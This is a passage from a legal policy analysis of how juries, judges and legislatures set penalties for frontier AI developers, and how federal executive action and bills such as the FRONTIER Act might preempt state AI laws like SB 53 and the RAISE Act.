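A formula for calculating the amount may not solve the problem, because jurors may not follow it. Viscusi (2001), in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, tested Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier on people eligible for jury service. He gave them instructions for calculating punitive damages from the harm and the chance that the company would escape liability. Many participants didn't follow the formula, even though he supplied the numbers.

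A jury in a real AI case would have a harder task because experts would disagree about the numbers. Weil's formula also has more inputs than the multiplier, so jurors are unlikely to apply it more consistently.

Jurors may also object to a company weighing safety against cost. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. A developer that estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and released its model anyway might therefore face a larger award than one that never made an estimate. That would discourage the risk assessments that frontier AI laws are supposed to encourage.

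### Judges may do better, but not necessarily much better

Eisenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, compared real awards by judges and juries in nearly 9,000 trials over one year in 45 of the largest US counties. They found no substantial evidence that juries awarded punitive damages more often than judges. The usual relationship between punitive damages and compensation was also very similar for both, though jury awards varied somewhat more.

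Hersch and Viscusi (2004) analysed data from the same survey in *Punitive Damages: How Judges and Juries Perform* and disagreed, concluding that juries were more likely than judges to award punitive damages and awarded more. They also found 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, 95% of them made by juries. Neither study could assign cases to judges and juries at random. Plaintiffs with shocking facts may prefer juries, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

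The two findings are easier to reconcile if judges and juries behave alike in ordinary cases but less alike in extreme ones. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, so the 63 very large awards are probably more relevant. But few of the judges in these studies would have had to value a small chance of mass death, and we have no good reason to assume they would have valued it accurately.

Judges are also susceptible to irrelevant numbers. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked federal magistrate judges to choose compensation for a seriously injured man. Some judges first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that his case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. Those judges awarded 29% less on average than the others. A $1 million maximum in a frontier law could similarly make $500,000 seem moderate to a judge, even if the violation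 added $100 million of expected harm. A higher maximum could lead judges to set larger penalties than some violations deserve.

A legislature can avoid some of these mistakes because it has time to hear experts before an accident and can apply one scale to every company. But it also hears from companies that want a low maximum, and it must choose the figure without knowing the facts of any case. The 90% cut to New York's penalty came from political negotiation, not from a new estimate of the danger. It would probably be best for the legislature to set a high maximum and list the relevant factors, including the probability and size of the harm risked, and for a judge to choose the amount with help from experts. A jury could still decide disputed facts, such as whether executives knew about a failed test.

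### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* reports that the department set up a task force for this in January 2026, but that its existence alone doesn't displace a state law. A memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists possible grounds for a challenge, including that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations.

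In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*). Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August, the department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

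In July 2026, WSGR Data Advisor reported that there had been no federal challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and said Illinois's law might be more open to one because it requires audits. The equal protection argument against Colorado's law wouldn't fit these laws, since they don't concern discrimination. More relevant are xAI's other arguments, that Colorado's disclosure duties compelled it to speak and that the law regulated conduct outside the state. A developer could likewise argue that having to publish a safety framework compels speech. The argument about out-of-state conduct has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including those raised in other states.

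If a court struck down SB 53, the law's penalties would disappear. Tort claims would survive, and so would the UCL, because it applies to every business. An injured person could no longer use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of negligence and would have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

### What the bills in Congress would do

Congress has more power than the president to displace state penalties. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The word "new" could lead to a dispute about whether existing duties would survive, but the sponsors clearly mean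 to replace them.

The federal penalties would be much larger. A large developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 200-day violation could bring the $200 million penalty needed in the earlier example. The maximum would rise to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model. State attorneys general could opt in and seek the ordinary penalties. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), which concerned federal water pollution penalties, a jury would probably decide whether the developer had broken the law, and a judge would set the amount.

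States would have less control over these cases, however. A state couldn't sue a company for violating the bill's independent verification rules while the US attorney general was already suing it over the same violation. If the state had sued first, its case would have to wait (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The state could resume only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore halt a strong state case by filing its own, then settle for a small penalty.

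| Federal measure | Penalties under state frontier laws | Ordinary tort claims |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 executive order | Survive unless a court strikes down the law | Survive |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Displaced for three years | Expressly preserved |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Displaced, with federal penalties instead | Probably survive as generally applicable law |
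| Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft | Displaced only where they conflict with the federal rules | Generally preserved, except where a specific provision conflicts |

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. But eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the draft expressly spared common-law remedies, which include most tort claims. Blackburn's draft is narrower and displaces state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. It also protects general bodies of common law (Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

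Without such clauses, a ban on state "regulation" may also cover lawsuits. A Senate Commerce Committee document opposing one proposed ban warned that it would block wrongful death cases involving AI, because the Supreme Court has treated common-law claims as a form of regulation.

Even an express exception may not save every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal car safety statute preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still barred a suit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal plan to let carmakers choose among several safety devices. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a federally licensed reviewer had found its safeguards acceptable under the FRONTIER Act. The injured person would answer that the reviewer's approval set a minimum standard and didn't give the developer a right to release the model.

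The FRONTIER Act would also largely protect licensed reviewers from liability. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, a victim could sue the reviewer only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Tort law would still give developers a reason to be careful, but would give reviewers much less of one.

The November 2026 elections have made these terms less certain. Democrats will control both houses from January. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to displace only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. Courts might then have to decide whether a state law with similar duties but a lower penalty counts as less stringent. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the revised bill.

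The advocacy group ARI says that under the version introduced in July, state rules would lose their force immediately, while the private market for safety reviews would take years to establish. Until the federal system was working, much of the deterrence for developers might have to come from injured people's tort suits and general statutes like the UCL.
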